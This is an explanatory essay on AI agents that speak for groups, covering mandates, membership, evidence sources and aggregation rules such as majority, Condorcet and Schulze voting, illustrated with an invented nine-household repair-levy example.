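# AI agents that speak for groups: mandates by majority, consensus or compromise

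## What it means for an AI agent to speak for a group

An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks for someone without step-by-step supervision. Most current agents run on a large language model, software that has learned to read and write from huge amounts of text. People have started to use agents as representatives. A residents' association could send an agent to talk to the landlord about repairs, or a political party could have one explain its position on a bill. The members of such groups rarely agree, so somebody has to decide what counts as the group's view before an agent can state it.

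### Representatives, mediators and simulations

A group representative is an AI agent that states and defends the position of several people in a decision they share with others. An individual representative does the same for one person. A mediator drafts a shared text from everyone's input and does not speak for any particular participant. A simulation of a population predicts what its members would say, usually for a researcher, and nobody has asked it to act for them. The same language model could do all four jobs, and researchers use "digital twin" for several of them, so readers can easily lose track of which one an experiment tested.

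The most developed group representatives so far are the digital twins of six Swiss parties in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026), built from agents that stand for 138 individual lawmakers. Each lawmaker agent draws on a structured record of one politician's votes and speeches between December 2003 and December 2023. Given a bill, it writes a position that has to match the politician's recorded vote. The party twin then drafts four candidate statements of at most 200 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The lawmaker agents react to each draft, the draft with the highest average rating wins, and their complaints about it feed into the next round. After five rounds the party has its statement. Speaking for a party also involves defending its position against others, which the twins never had to do in the experiment.

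In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) tested whether an AI agent could represent an individual member of a group. They used data from British discussion groups of three to five people. Each participant wrote an opinion on a political question, a mediator drafted a statement, the participants criticised the draft, and the mediator revised it. The researchers trained a language model to write a participant's critique in that person's place, then checked whether the revised statement was any worse for the person.

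That check uses a definition of good representation. In it, f(π, τ) is the outcome when people behave according to π under the decision procedure τ. If π* is how the real people behave and π̃ is the same behavior with agents substituted for some of them, the agents represent those people well when f(π̃, τ) is worth as much to everyone, on average, as f(π*, τ), for every procedure τ under consideration. An agent can meet this standard without copying the person's words. The trained models did well by this standard. Substituting their critiques for those of one participant or all participants lowered the estimated agreement with the final statement little or not at all. However, those estimates came from another model, not the participants. The mediator also tended to disregard outlying critiques, which makes replacing a single person a fairly easy test to pass.

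The mediator in those discussions was the Habermas Machine, the best-known AI mediator. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) extends mediation to bargaining by placing a language model in a neutral role between negotiating parties, where it has to infer each side's interests from a short conversation. A system can also mediate within a group and represent that group to others. The Swiss party twin mediates among lawmaker agents and produces a text in which "we" refers to the party.

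Gudiño-Rosero's thesis also has a good example of a simulation. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, 267 volunteers made 8,719 choices between pairs of policies from the two main candidates' programmes. Gudiño-Rosero trained language models on some of these choices and used them to estimate what all 267 people wanted. A sample of 5% of the volunteers, about 13 people, explained roughly 30% of the variation in how popular the policies were with everyone. Adding the models' predictions for further volunteers raised the figure to about 75%. This is a large improvement in estimating what a population thinks, but none of the volunteers had appointed a model to speak for them.

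In *HABERMOLT*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) also object that people imitated by a simulation cannot see or correct the statements it generates in their name. In *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, Low and Duys worry that an agent may predict a person's preferences correctly and still have no authority from that person to act on them. They agree that agents will need new technical and social arrangements before they can act responsibly on anyone's behalf.

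It is harder to check whether an agent speaks accurately for a group than for one person. Jarrett and colleagues could compare their agent's output with what the participant actually wrote and where the discussion then went. Revel and Pénigaud (2025) argue in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* that there is no corresponding fact for a group, such as a party or a building full of tenants, because no collective will exists independently of the procedure people use to find it. Opinion polling rests on the assumption that a small random sample can stand for everybody, while some online platforms treat a statement as representative if people who otherwise disagree endorse it. Both methods involve a choice about what "representative" means, and so does using a language model to summarise opinions.

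For Revel and Pénigaud, a reasonable picture of the collective will still has to respond when people's preferences really change, and it can be wrong. They would use such pictures to help a group understand itself, but they warn against using them to make binding decisions. In practice, this means an auditor can check whether an agent representing a group applied its rule correctly, but can't check the rule against some truer version of what the group wants.

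### Views are combined twice

An aggregation rule turns many members' views into one output. An agent that represents a group depends on two such rules. Inside the group, a rule R turns the members' views v₁, …, vₙ into the agent's position, p = R(v₁, …, vₙ). When the agent meets other parties, a second rule S turns p and their positions q₁, …, qₖ into a decision, d = S(p, q₁, …, qₖ). S takes only p from the group, so any disagreement that R removed is lost unless the agent has instructions to report it.

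Even when the rule for instructing each agent and the rule for the agents' joint decision both seem fair, the result can be one that most members oppose. Suppose three associations of three households each vote on a proposal, and each sends an agent to a joint meeting. Two associations vote two to one in favour, and the third votes unanimously against. If each agent states its own majority's view, and the meeting also decides by majority, the proposal passes by two agents to one, even though five of the nine households oppose it.

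Designers can also add layers between a group's members and the agent that speaks for them. In a variant of the Swiss system, Gudiño-Rosero first sorted each party's lawmakers into factions, or subsets whose views are closer to one another's than to the rest of the party's. Each faction produced its own statement, and the party twin worked from those. Compared with the single-layer version, the result reflected the views of more factions for the Greens and the centrist party Die Mitte, but fewer for the other parties tested. An extra layer therefore changes what the agent says, but designers can't assume beforehand in which direction.

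### The five parts of a mandate

The agent's mandate is its instructions. A complete one settles five things:

- Membership: whom the agent speaks for. In an apartment building this could mean the leaseholders, or everyone who lives there.
- Evidence: what the agent uses to learn the members' views, such as a ballot, an interview, past behaviour or a model's prediction.
- Rule: how those views become one position.
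- Discretion: how far the agent may depart from that position without going back to the members.
- Expiry: when the agent must stop relying on what it has and ask again.

The same list can describe an existing system, the Swiss party twin. Its membership is the party's national lawmakers, and Gudiño-Rosero acknowledges that their views may not cover the whole party. Its evidence is the legislative record, and its rule picks the draft with the highest average rating. It has almost no discretion, since the lawmaker agents must follow recorded votes and the twin may not add a position of its own. It also has no expiry date. The record stops in December 2023, but the twin speaks about bills that went to voters as late as 2026. This gap is sensible in an experiment because it keeps later information out of the test, but it would be a defect in a party's actual spokesman.

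People who design agents for individuals have run into the same gaps. The Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, describes a problem of "delegated discretion", in which an agent needs some way to decide when to act alone and when to return to the human, especially if a decision is ambiguous or the stakes are high. In *Augmented Democracy*, the physicist César Hidalgo asked whether the preferences people give to a digital representative should expire.

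Most of the difficulty in speaking for a group is in choosing the rule that turns its members' views into a group view. Under majority rule, the group's view is the one more than half the members prefer to the alternative. A consensus is a position that all members, or a stated large share of them, accept even if it is not their first choice. A compromise is a position between the members' first choices, which the group reaches by averaging or trading concessions.

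Majority, consensus and compromise require different evidence, so a mandate can specify a good rule without the evidence needed to apply it. A majority decision between two options requires only knowing which one each member prefers. Consensus requires knowing which options members would tolerate, and a ballot that records only favourites doesn't show that. Compromise by averaging makes sense only if the options lie on a scale, such as euros or years. Compromise by trading concessions requires knowing how much each issue matters to each member.

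Ordinary language doesn't clearly separate majority, consensus and compromise. Hidalgo, discussing compromise, imagines a bill that 30% of people support, 25% reject and 45% abstain on, and suggests rewriting it until it has enough support. The rewriting could well be a compromise, but "enough support" is a separate test, which might mean a bare majority or something close to unanimity. Telling an agent to "find a compromise everyone can accept" gives it two instructions, and there may be no position that satisfies both.

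### Delegates and trustees

Political thinkers debated how much discretion a representative should have long before AI agents existed. A delegate carries out the members' stated wishes, while a trustee acts on its own judgement of their interests. The classic case for the trustee is Edmund Burke's *Speech to the Electors of Bristol* of November 1774, in which he rejected the idea that voters could bind their member of parliament with instructions. He said that a representative who gives up his judgement to the voters' opinion "betrays, instead of serving you". He argued that lawmaking is a matter of reason, and that binding instructions fix the conclusion before the discussion and leave the decision to people who may be three hundred miles from where the arguments are heard.

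*The Concept of Representation* (Pitkin, 1967) explains that Burke thought of interests as objective, independent of what particular people happen to want. A trustee needs some such belief, because otherwise there is nothing for its judgement to be right about. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*, Pitkin wanted to preserve both demands: representatives stay free to act on their understanding of people's interests, and the people judge them by the reasons they give for disobeying. The encyclopedia objects that Pitkin never adequately says how to identify anyone's objective interests.

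An AI trustee needs some way to judge what is good for the people it represents. In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used numerical estimates. Their delegate predicts how a voter would vote, while their trustee estimates how much a "yes" or a "no" would benefit that voter in the short and long run, then votes for the option with the higher total. The models represented invented voters one at a time, so the study is evidence about representing individuals rather than groups.

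Burke's point about distance carries over to an agent that negotiates for tenants. If the owner's engineer explains at the meeting that the roof won't survive another winter, the agent has that information and the households don't. But Burke was talking about a parliament with one common interest, which he contrasted with a "congress of ambassadors" from hostile interests. A meeting of tenants, owner and city looks a lot like the congress. An agent that followed Burke to the letter would weigh the owner's good along with the tenants', which would make it closer to a mediator. A trustee for the tenants has the narrower job of judging what is good for the tenants.

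An agent that speaks for a divided group needs an aggregation rule whether it acts as a delegate or a trustee. A delegate has no single wish to carry out until a rule produces one. A trustee has to decide whose interests come first when they clash, and its way of deciding is an aggregation rule even if nobody wrote it down.

### From augmented democracy to working systems

Hidalgo traces the idea of augmented democracy to a conversation in Santiago de Chile on 11 January 2018, and presented it in a TED talk soon afterwards. Each citizen would train a personal AI representative to predict how they would vote on each bill before parliament. Citizens could correct their representative, choose its algorithm and withdraw their data. The aim was to demand less of citizens' attention. Hidalgo noted that when Madrid let residents decide how to spend some €30 million, only a few proposals drew more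 than a few dozen votes. Hidalgo wanted unofficial, non-binding experiments, and thought the technology was not yet ready.

Some projects have tried to make a single AI agent represent a whole public. Sam, a virtual politician in New Zealand, was meant to learn the preferences of New Zealanders in general. In Tama City, a suburb of Tokyo, an "AI mayor" won 4,013 votes in 2018 and 516 in 2022. Such results are some evidence of voters' appetite for an AI candidate, but very little evidence of whether one could represent a divided public. Gudiño-Rosero contrasts these projects with augmented democracy, in which each agent answers to the individual it represents.

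Working systems appeared once language models were good enough, and most represent individuals, as in Hidalgo's design. In February 2025, Jarrett and colleagues published their stand-in participants, intended for simulations and explicitly not as substitutes for accountable humans. That October, Fulay and colleagues compared delegates with trustees. In May 2026, Low and colleagues described Habermolt, a public website where people's agents deliberate while their owners are away. The Swiss party twins, also from 2026, are the exception because they represent groups. The Collective Intelligence Project has said it wants to develop agents that represent both a person and their community, but its published tests measure how well models predict the answers of demographic groups. Much of the evidence about group representatives therefore has to come by analogy from agents that never had to represent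 members who disagreed.

### The levy example

We can try every rule on the same small, invented case. Nine households live in a building that needs repairs. Each will pay the same monthly levy, and the households, the building's owner and the city decide its amount together. One agent speaks for all nine households. Each household has named the levy it would prefer and the range it would accept.

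| Preferred levy (euros a month) | Households | Levies they would accept (euros a month) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 to 15 |
| 10 | 2 | 0 to 25 |
| 20 | 1 | 0 to 40 |
| 60 | 2 | 20 to 80 |
| 70 | 1 | 25 to 90 |
| 100 | 1 | 30 to 120 |

Five households want to pay 20 euros or less, four want to pay 60 or more, and nobody's first choice is in between. The agent will present one position to the owner and the city, and majority rule, consensus and compromise each lead to a different position.

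## Choosing whose views count and collecting them

### Who is a member, and who decides

The agent for the nine households first needs a list of members, and that list can decide the outcome. Suppose the two households that want no levy are subtenants who will move out before the repairs begin. If the association counts everyone who lives in the building, five of nine households want to pay 20 euros or less. If it counts only households with a long lease, four of the remaining seven want to pay 60 euros or more.

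Either list could be reasonable. The subtenants will never live under the new roof, but they will pay towards it for as long as they stay. An association could count the people who pay, those who will live with the result, or whoever its statutes name. It should decide before anyone sees the preferences, because after that, whoever writes the list is choosing the outcome. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) note in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* that anyone who deploys AI representatives in practice has to choose whom they represent. They mention the option of selecting people by how relevant they are to the decision, but then somebody has to judge relevance.

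A member can be on the list without having appointed the agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that democratic theorists have historically concentrated on people who hold elected or appointed office, and have stressed authorisation and accountability. For a residents' association, that would mean a vote to appoint the agent and some way to dismiss it. Even then, the agent would also speak for any household that voted against having one.

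Anthis and colleagues' experiment suggests that such a household might be right. They had 746 people in the United States divide a budget among AI safety priorities in one of three ways: by personally joining a discussion with AI agents, by sending an agent that had interviewed them, or by giving their input to a single AI system that wrote the policy alone. Average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 when participants spoke for themselves, 6.9 when they sent an agent and 6.1 when they used the single system. Participants generally agreed that their agent had represented their opinions accurately, and their ratings of its accuracy explained almost none of the gap in satisfaction between sending an agent and speaking for themselves. One participant complained of having "no agency in the discussion".

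These were individual representatives, and people who share one agent with eight neighbours may well feel the loss more. The obvious precaution is to let any member opt out and speak in person. If the household that prefers 100 euros opts out, the agent should tell the owner and the city that it now speaks for eight households.

Some members can't answer because, for example, they are in hospital or can't read the language of the ballot. Their views still count, so the association can translate the question, or ask a guardian or someone the member has chosen. If none of that works, it should record the member's view as "unknown". Letting a language model fill in the blank counts a prediction as a vote. Members who don't answer are rarely spread evenly across a group, so filling in many blanks this way can skew the result.

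### What each kind of evidence captures

An agent can learn what members think from several sources. Applied to the levy, they compare roughly as follows.

| Evidence | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Interview on the topic | The levy a member prefers, the range they would accept, and their reasons | Members who won't sit for an interview, and anything the interviewer fails to ask |
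| Stored profile | Values and circumstances that matter in many decisions | A view on this particular levy |
| Votes and speeches | What a member did when something was at stake | Questions that never came up, and members who never spoke |
| Demographic inference | A guess about everyone, including silent members | Differences between people who look alike on paper |

An interview on the topic is usually the best of these, but a model can still misread one. Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, describe a teaching tool built on voice interviews with 90 people in the United States. The interviews covered the minimum wage and whether companies should hire domestic applicants first, and the interviewees had already voted on a proposal about each. A language model read the transcripts and predicted those votes correctly 82% of the time on average. An 18% error rate is high, given that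 the interviewer had asked about nearly the same issues. When an interview will inform a group decision, the interviewer should end by asking the member the actual question and recording the answer.

Votes and speeches have the advantage that members produced them for a real purpose. The lawmaker agents behind the Swiss party twins can draw on two decades of votes and speeches, but few tenants leave such a record. A vote also depends on the options available at the time. A household that rejected a 90-euro levy last year might have wanted a 60-euro levy, or none.

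Inferring people's views from their demographics takes the least effort, and early work on augmented democracy tested how accurate it is. In the Brazilian experiment, which Gudiño-Rosero first published with Grandi and Hidalgo in 2024, the researchers trained six language models on data from half of the volunteers. They then gave the models the age, sex, education, location and political orientation of each person in the other half, and had them predict which policy that person had picked from each pair. The best model got 76.68% of the choices right, compared with 50% for guessing.

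The models had learned more than party loyalty. The researchers compared them with a rule that assumes left-wing voters always pick Lula's proposals and conservatives always pick Bolsonaro's. When left-wing participants chose a proposal from Lula's programme, the rule predicted 71% of the choices and every model predicted at least 80%. The models also did better than chance when both proposals came from the same candidate, a case in which the rule can't make a prediction.

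These models are old and newer ones may do better, but even a fairly accurate predictor can be a poor basis for a close decision. Suppose the nine households must choose between levies of 20 and 60 euros and are split five to four. If an agent predicts each household's choice with 77% accuracy, and its errors are independent, it will name the wrong majority about 41% of the time. At the 82% accuracy that Ravi and colleagues reached, it would still be wrong about 38% of the time. In a very large group, errors that are equally common on both sides shrink the majority's predicted lead without reversing it, which helps explain why such predictions can work for large populations but fail for the few households in one building.

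Errors may not be equally common on both sides, though. All six models predicted liberals better than conservatives and centrists, and college-educated people better than those without a college education, even after the researchers balanced the training data. An agent with that flaw would misreport some kinds of member more often than others.

A person's own words are better evidence of their views than their demographics are. Jarrett and colleagues gave their models different information about a participant and checked how well each version predicted a critique the participant wrote. Versions given the person's opinions and critiques on other questions did much better than versions given only a demographic profile, and adding the profile to those texts made almost no difference. Some of this advantage may come from style, since a model also scores higher for matching the way someone writes.

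### How Habermolt's agents learn a member's views

On the deliberation website Habermolt, each agent relies on a stored profile of its user. The agent interviews the user and writes what it considers worth recording into a memory, a free-text document that it uses in every deliberation. When it joins a deliberation, it writes a short opinion that is supposed to express how the user would see the issue.

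Users can send their agent to a specific deliberation, in which case it first interviews them in depth on that topic and updates its memory. The agent can also join deliberations by itself. Users set how often it looks for new ones, and it enters those for which it judges its memory sufficient, without consulting them. This lets the platform grow, because users needn't know about most of the discussions their agents join. They can later edit the opinions their agents give, but few do.

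Before an agent gives a user's opinion, its model chooses the interview questions, what to save to memory, which deliberations to enter and which parts of the memory matter there. For example, a tenant might tell such an agent that she lives on a pension and worries about damp. Both facts bear on the levy, but they support opposite positions. If the agent now has to write her opinion on it, the model must fill in how she would weigh them.

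Low and colleagues tested whether opinions written from memory are as varied as opinions written after an interview on the topic. They measured the cosine similarity between opinions in the same deliberation. This measure compares texts after software has turned each one into a list of numbers, a and b:

similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The value is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction, and lower when the texts have less in common.

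| How the agent produced the opinion | Mean similarity | Opinions |
|---|---|---|
| From memory, on Habermolt's own system | 0.745 | 766 |
| By an agent running elsewhere | 0.747 | 107 |
| After an interview on the topic | 0.649 | 33 |

Opinions that agents wrote from memory were more alike. In the most extreme deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is", although all but one of the agents had a substantial memory of their user. Agents with longer user profiles wrote, if anything, slightly less distinctive opinions (the correlation between profile length and an opinion's similarity to its peers was +0.15).

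### When the model's view replaces the member's

The model probably fell back on its default stance, the position a language model takes on an issue when it isn't told whom it represents. If an agent's memory contains little about the topic, the model fills the gap with much the same material for every agent. The agents running elsewhere presumably used a wider range of models, and their opinions were just as alike, so the pattern probably isn't specific to one model.

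Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, put this idea into a formula. Let θ be what a member really wants and μ what the model assumes about people in general. The member reveals a share α of their preferences, from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything. On average, the agent then states

E[θ′] = λ(α) θ + (1 − λ(α)) μ

where the weight λ(α) rises from 0 to 1 as the member reveals more. A member who reveals nothing gets the model's assumption.

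Suppose the model assumes that people want to pay 40 euros, and the nine households have revealed enough for the model to give that evidence a weight of one half. The agent will report a household that wants to pay 0 as wanting to pay 20, which is more than it would accept, and a household that wants to pay 100 as wanting to pay 70. The gap between the extremes shrinks from 100 euros to 50, but the average only rises from 36.7 to 38.3 euros, so an auditor who looked only at the average would see nothing wrong.

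The formula comes from a theoretical model with two members, in which revealing preferences takes effort. A member who already agrees with the model's assumption has no reason to reveal anything, and nobody finds it worthwhile to reveal everything. People with unusual views therefore have to work harder to be heard. Members who differ from the assumption in the same direction may also rely on each other to do the explaining.

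Low and colleagues call Habermolt's data "suggestive" support for this account, which seems right. The comparison rests on only 33 opinions from topic interviews. They argue that differences between users can't explain the gap alone, but users chose whether to take an interview, and people with strong or unusual views may be more likely to want one. The interviews may also have covered more divisive questions. Cosine similarity reflects shared phrasing as well as shared positions, so two agents that defend different policies in the same stock language could still score as similar. Low and colleagues also acknowledge that users with longer profiles may be a narrower group to begin with.

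A better test would compare opinions for the same people on the same question. The agent would write one opinion from memory and another after an interview, and the model would write a third with no information about anyone. If the opinion from memory resembled the third more than the one from the interview, that would be strong evidence of the default stance.

### Judging an agent by the outcome

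Variety is only an indirect sign of good representation, since members sometimes agree. Jarrett and colleagues use a more direct standard, that swapping in an agent should leave the outcome worth as much to everyone on average. This standard also accounts for small errors that can add up over several rounds of discussion, which comparing replies one at a time would miss.

Their measure of how far an agent falls short can be written as

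shortfall = max over τ and Q of L( E[Q(ω*)], E[Q(ω̃)] )

Here τ is the decision procedure, ω* is the outcome when the real people take part, and ω̃ is the outcome when agents take their place. Q gives the value of an outcome to each participant, E is the average over chance, and L measures the difference between the two results. A perfect representative has a shortfall of zero. Because the formula takes the maximum, an agent has to do well under every procedure on the list.

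How much an agent's error matters depends on how the group decides. Suppose an agent reports 0 euros for a household that prefers 10. In a vote between 20 and 60 euros the mistake is harmless, because the household would vote for 20 either way. If the group averages the nine figures, the mistake lowers the result from 36.7 to 35.6 euros. An auditor who has tested an agent under majority rule therefore can't assume that it will be adequate for a compromise.

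The standard can also miss misreported views. In that vote, the agent of any household on the losing side could report the opposite of the household's view and still score perfectly, because the result would not change. People who expect to lose still tend to want their objection on the record, so the outcome test needs a second check in which members read what the agent wrote.

Jarrett and colleagues used 1,662 discussion episodes with 2,290 participants. They trained the agents on 1,332 episodes and tested them on the other 330, with no participant or question appearing in both sets. The agents had either 1 billion or 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Each agent wrote only critiques, using the participant's own written opinion on the question.

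Unlike the trained models, the untrained ones significantly lowered the estimated agreement with the final statement, whether they replaced one participant or all of them. The researchers also had a larger language model judge the final statements against those produced from the real critiques. When one participant was replaced, even the weakest agent, the small untrained model, scored only 13% below the best possible score. When all participants were replaced, the gap grew to 30%, and the large trained model did notably better than the rest.

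The outcome measure can miss whether an agent passed on what a person cared about. In one of their examples, a participant supported a wealth tax but worried that a severe one would drive rich people out of the country. The small trained model left out this worry and wrote that it agreed with the draft and that the draft captured the nuances well. The large trained model included the worry. The two agents would have scored the same if the mediator had produced the same final statement in both cases.

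The experiment therefore supports a fairly modest use of such agents, in which members write down their own views once and agents then react to successive drafts for them. It provides much less support for agents that have to work out the members' views themselves.

### Speaking for people who are absent

Some people affected by a decision won't be on any list of people to consult. Future tenants, for example, will live under the roof that the nine households repair or neglect, but they can't be interviewed. Several researchers have used language models to represent such people.

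Fulay and Roy (2025), in *The Empty Chair*, tried this at a three-day assembly of 19 students on campus sustainability. The students had signed up because they cared about the subject, so sceptics were missing, as were the university's staff and neighbours. Software transcribed each small group's conversation, and a language model invented three people whom the decisions might affect, at least one of whom had to have little interest in sustainability. Students could read each persona's biography, its objections and what it found missing from the discussion, and could generate a question from its point of view.

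Many of the personas were local shop owners or facilities staff. Students said these personas raised points they had overlooked, and some groups adopted questions about costs for small businesses that closely followed the personas' suggestions. The students rejected most of the generated questions, often as too general or as repeats of their own.

Some evidence also suggests that such personas affect how a discussion goes. In *Consensus or Diversity?*, Xia, Wang and colleagues built their personas from a Dutch climate survey with over 12,000 respondents, which gives them a firmer basis than invented ones. They compared an AI system that introduced missing personas with one that looked for common ground. When the system introduced personas, fewer participants moved further in the direction their group already leaned. But the study had only 16 participants, all from one master's course.

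The case for such agents is strongest where ordinary participation fails. In Rotterdam, where turnout ranges from 60% in affluent areas to 21% elsewhere, *Filling the Empty Chair* (Blom, 2025) developed AI personas to bring citizens' perspectives into municipal policy discussions. People have long spoken for others in a similar way. *The Conscription of Informal Political Representatives* (2021), by the philosopher Wendy Salkin, uses "informal political representation" to mean speaking or acting on behalf of others without having been elected or selected through a systematic procedure. In *Democracy within, justice without*, Salkin calls it a potential "political lifeline" for oppressed and marginalised groups. Salkin also reports sceptics' objections, including that such representatives are unauthorised and unaccountable.

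Those charges apply more strongly to the personas. Nobody asked the shop owners near the campus whether they wanted to be portrayed, and Fulay and Roy didn't collect their opinion of the result. People can't contradict a persona they don't know exists. Fulay and Roy also warn that organisations might use personas instead of recruiting real participants. One student worried that the tool could "stifle diverse voices" for that reason. According to a later abstract of *The Empty Chair*, participants were especially sceptical that language models could accurately portray already underrepresented groups.

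Whether a persona can help depends partly on why the group is absent. Mills and Sætra (2025), in *Algorithms in the room*, distinguish groups that decision-makers have merely overlooked from groups whose interests they would oppose anyway. A persona that reminds decision-makers of a group may be enough if the group was overlooked, but it won't do much for a group they oppose. It might also give them an excuse to claim they had listened to that group.

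A persona that asks a question needs far less authority than one that takes a position, because the people in the room can ignore a bad question. The tenants' agent could reasonably ask what repairs will cost if the building waits ten years. It shouldn't add an imaginary future tenant as a tenth household. If the model decided that this tenant would want to pay 100 euros, the average would rise from 36.7 to 43 euros even though no real person had been added.

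### Checks before aggregation

A designer or auditor can run several checks before the agent applies any rule to the members' views:

- Fix the membership list before collecting preferences. Afterwards, work out the result under any other list that someone could reasonably defend. If the majority flips, the members should know that before the agent speaks.
- Label every entry by its source: the member stated it, the model inferred it from the member's own words or record, or the model guessed it from demographics. Count a guess as an answer only if the member has agreed to that.
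- Show members their own entries and ask them to confirm. A right to make corrections isn't enough, since most people will never use it.
- Have the model produce an entry with no information about anyone. If many members' entries look like this one, go back and interview them on the topic.
- Swap two members' files and run the agent again. If the entries hardly change, the agent isn't using the files.
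- Hide the answers of some members who did respond, have the model predict them, and compare its error rates across different kinds of member. A model that is much worse at predicting the low-levy households shouldn't fill in blanks for any of them.

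## Instructing the agent to state the majority view

Once the agent has a confirmed view from every member, majority rule is the simplest way to turn those views into a position. The instructions depend on the question. If there are two options, the agent only needs to count how many members favor each. If members each give a figure on a scale, it takes the middle value. If they rank a list of options, it makes a series of comparisons, which may not produce a clear winner.

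### Two options

If the households must choose whether to repair the roof this year or next, the agent counts how many prefer each and states the option with more support. In symbols, let vᵢ be 1 if member i prefers the first option, −1 if they prefer the second and 0 if they abstain. The group's view is the first option if v₁ + … + vₙ is above zero and the second if it is below zero, and the group is tied if the sum is zero.

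In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that majority rule is the only rule for two options that meets four conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* sets them out, and in plain words they are:

- Any votes: the rule gives a result, which may be a tie, for every possible combination of votes.
- Equal members: if two members swap votes, the result stays the same.
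- Equal options: if every member switches sides, the result switches too.
- Responsiveness: if a member moves towards an option, the result never moves away from it, and one such move is enough to break a tie.

An association that wants a different rule therefore has to give up one of these conditions. If leaseholders' votes count double, members are no longer equal. If raising the levy takes two thirds of the votes, the existing levy has an advantage. Such an advantage can be reasonable, as the presumption of innocence is in a jury trial, but the association should choose it deliberately.

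### A figure on a scale

For the levy, the agent lines up the nine preferred figures and takes the middle one, the median:

0, 0, 10, 10, **20**, 60, 60, 70, 100

If each household prefers levies nearer its own figure, 20 euros beats every other levy in a majority vote. Any lower levy loses because the household that wants 20 and the four that want more all prefer 20, and any higher levy loses because the four that want less side with that household instead. The economist Duncan Black proved the general result in 1948 for groups with an odd number of members. It requires single-peaked preferences, meaning that each member has one favourite point on the scale and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction.

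Four of the nine households want to pay 60 euros or more, and they get no concession. Only one household wants to pay 20. An agent would be wrong to tell the owner that "most households want a levy of 20 euros", but it could correctly say that a majority would choose 20 euros over any other figure if the two were compared directly.

The median would stay at 20 euros if the household that wants 100 claimed to want 1,000, but it would rise to 60 if the middle household changed its preference to 60. With an even number of members, the majority view may not be a single figure. If the 100-euro household opts out, the two middle figures are 10 and 20, and no levy in that range can beat another in it by a majority. The mandate should specify in advance which levy in that range the agent will state.

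### Ranked options with no clear winner

When members rank several options, the agent compares every pair. If one option beats each of the others by a majority, the agent should state that option as the majority view. Such an option is called a Condorcet winner, after the eighteenth-century French theorist Nicolas de Condorcet, and does not always exist.

Suppose nine households in another building can do nothing about the roof, patch it for 20 euros a month or replace it for 60.

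| Households | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Do nothing | Patch | Replace |
| 3 | Patch | Replace | Do nothing |
| 2 | Replace | Do nothing | Patch |

The last two households think patching wastes money, so they would rather do nothing than patch. Their preferences aren't single-peaked, because the option they like least is in the middle of the price scale. Doing nothing beats patching by 6 to 3, patching beats replacing by 7 to 2, and replacing beats doing nothing by 5 to 4. Every option loses to another, which is called a Condorcet cycle, so the instruction to "state what the majority prefers" gives the agent no answer.

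*The Schulze Method of Voting* (Schulze, 2018) describes a way to choose a winner anyway. It uses chains of majority wins that lead from one option to another, where each chain is as strong as its narrowest win. For each pair of options, the agent finds the strongest chain in each direction and ranks the option with the stronger chain higher.

In this building, doing nothing beats patching directly with 6 votes. The only chain back goes from patching to replacing (7 votes) and from replacing to doing nothing (5 votes), so its strength is 5, and doing nothing ranks above patching. Doing nothing also ranks above replacing, because its chain through patching has a strength of 6, while replacing's direct win over doing nothing has a strength of 5. Doing nothing therefore wins. This result goes against the narrowest of the three majorities, so the agent should add that five of the nine households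 would rather replace the roof than do nothing.

Longer chains of wins can make the winner less obvious. In Schulze's first example, 21 voters rank four options, and option d wins even though it loses to c by 12 votes to 9. Option d beats b, b beats a, and a beats c. The narrowest of these wins is 13 to 8, which is stronger than c's direct win over d.

Schulze counts more than 200 organisations, with over four million members in total, that use the method as of October 2026, and lists both the Habermas Machine and Habermolt among the systems that rely on it. *Axiomatic Tools for Separating Electoral Control Types* proves that if one option beats every other in head-to-head majority votes (a Condorcet winner), it is always the only Schulze winner. For the levy, the method would give 20 euros. It also resists "clones", near-copies of an option that can change the winner under some other rules.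 This matters when a language model drafts the options, since it can easily write the same proposal several times in slightly different words.

Under the Schulze method, removing a losing option can still change the winner. If the contractor withdraws the offer to patch the roof, for example, replacing the roof beats doing nothing by 5 to 4 and becomes the winner. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that any rule for ranking three or more options that avoids this problem must fail on some sets of preferences, rank options inconsistently, ignore unanimous preferences or let one member dictate the result. An auditor can at least remove each losing option in turn and see whether the winner changes.

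How often cycles happen depends on how varied people's preferences are. If every combination of rankings were equally likely, large groups would probably have cycles. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, even small systematic departures from that assumption can make cycles much rarer. Discussion may also make them rarer by getting members to see the options along a common scale. Results from deliberative polls, which record people's preferences before and after a group discussion, are consistent with this.

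### Linked questions

Even yes-or-no questions can cause problems for an agent if the answers depend on one another. Suppose the nine households are considering a lift, and all agree that the building should install one only if they need it and can afford it.

| Households | Do we need a lift? | Can we afford it? | Should we install it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No | No |
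| 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority view | Yes, 6 to 3 | Yes, 6 to 3 | No, 6 to 3 |

The majority's answers are inconsistent even though each household's are consistent, a problem philosophers call the discursive dilemma. It is a danger for an agent that answers questions one at a time. The owner could ask whether the residents need a lift, then whether they can afford one, and reasonably take two accurate yes answers as agreement to install it.

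Changing the voting rule won't solve the problem in general. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, prove that no rule can always give a group a complete and consistent set of answers while meeting three modest conditions: it works for any consistent views members might hold, gives every member equal weight, and treats every question the same way.

The usual solution is to give some questions priority. In premise-driven voting, members vote on the reasons and the conclusion follows from those votes, so the agent would support the lift. In conclusion-driven voting, members vote only on the final question, and the agent would oppose the lift.

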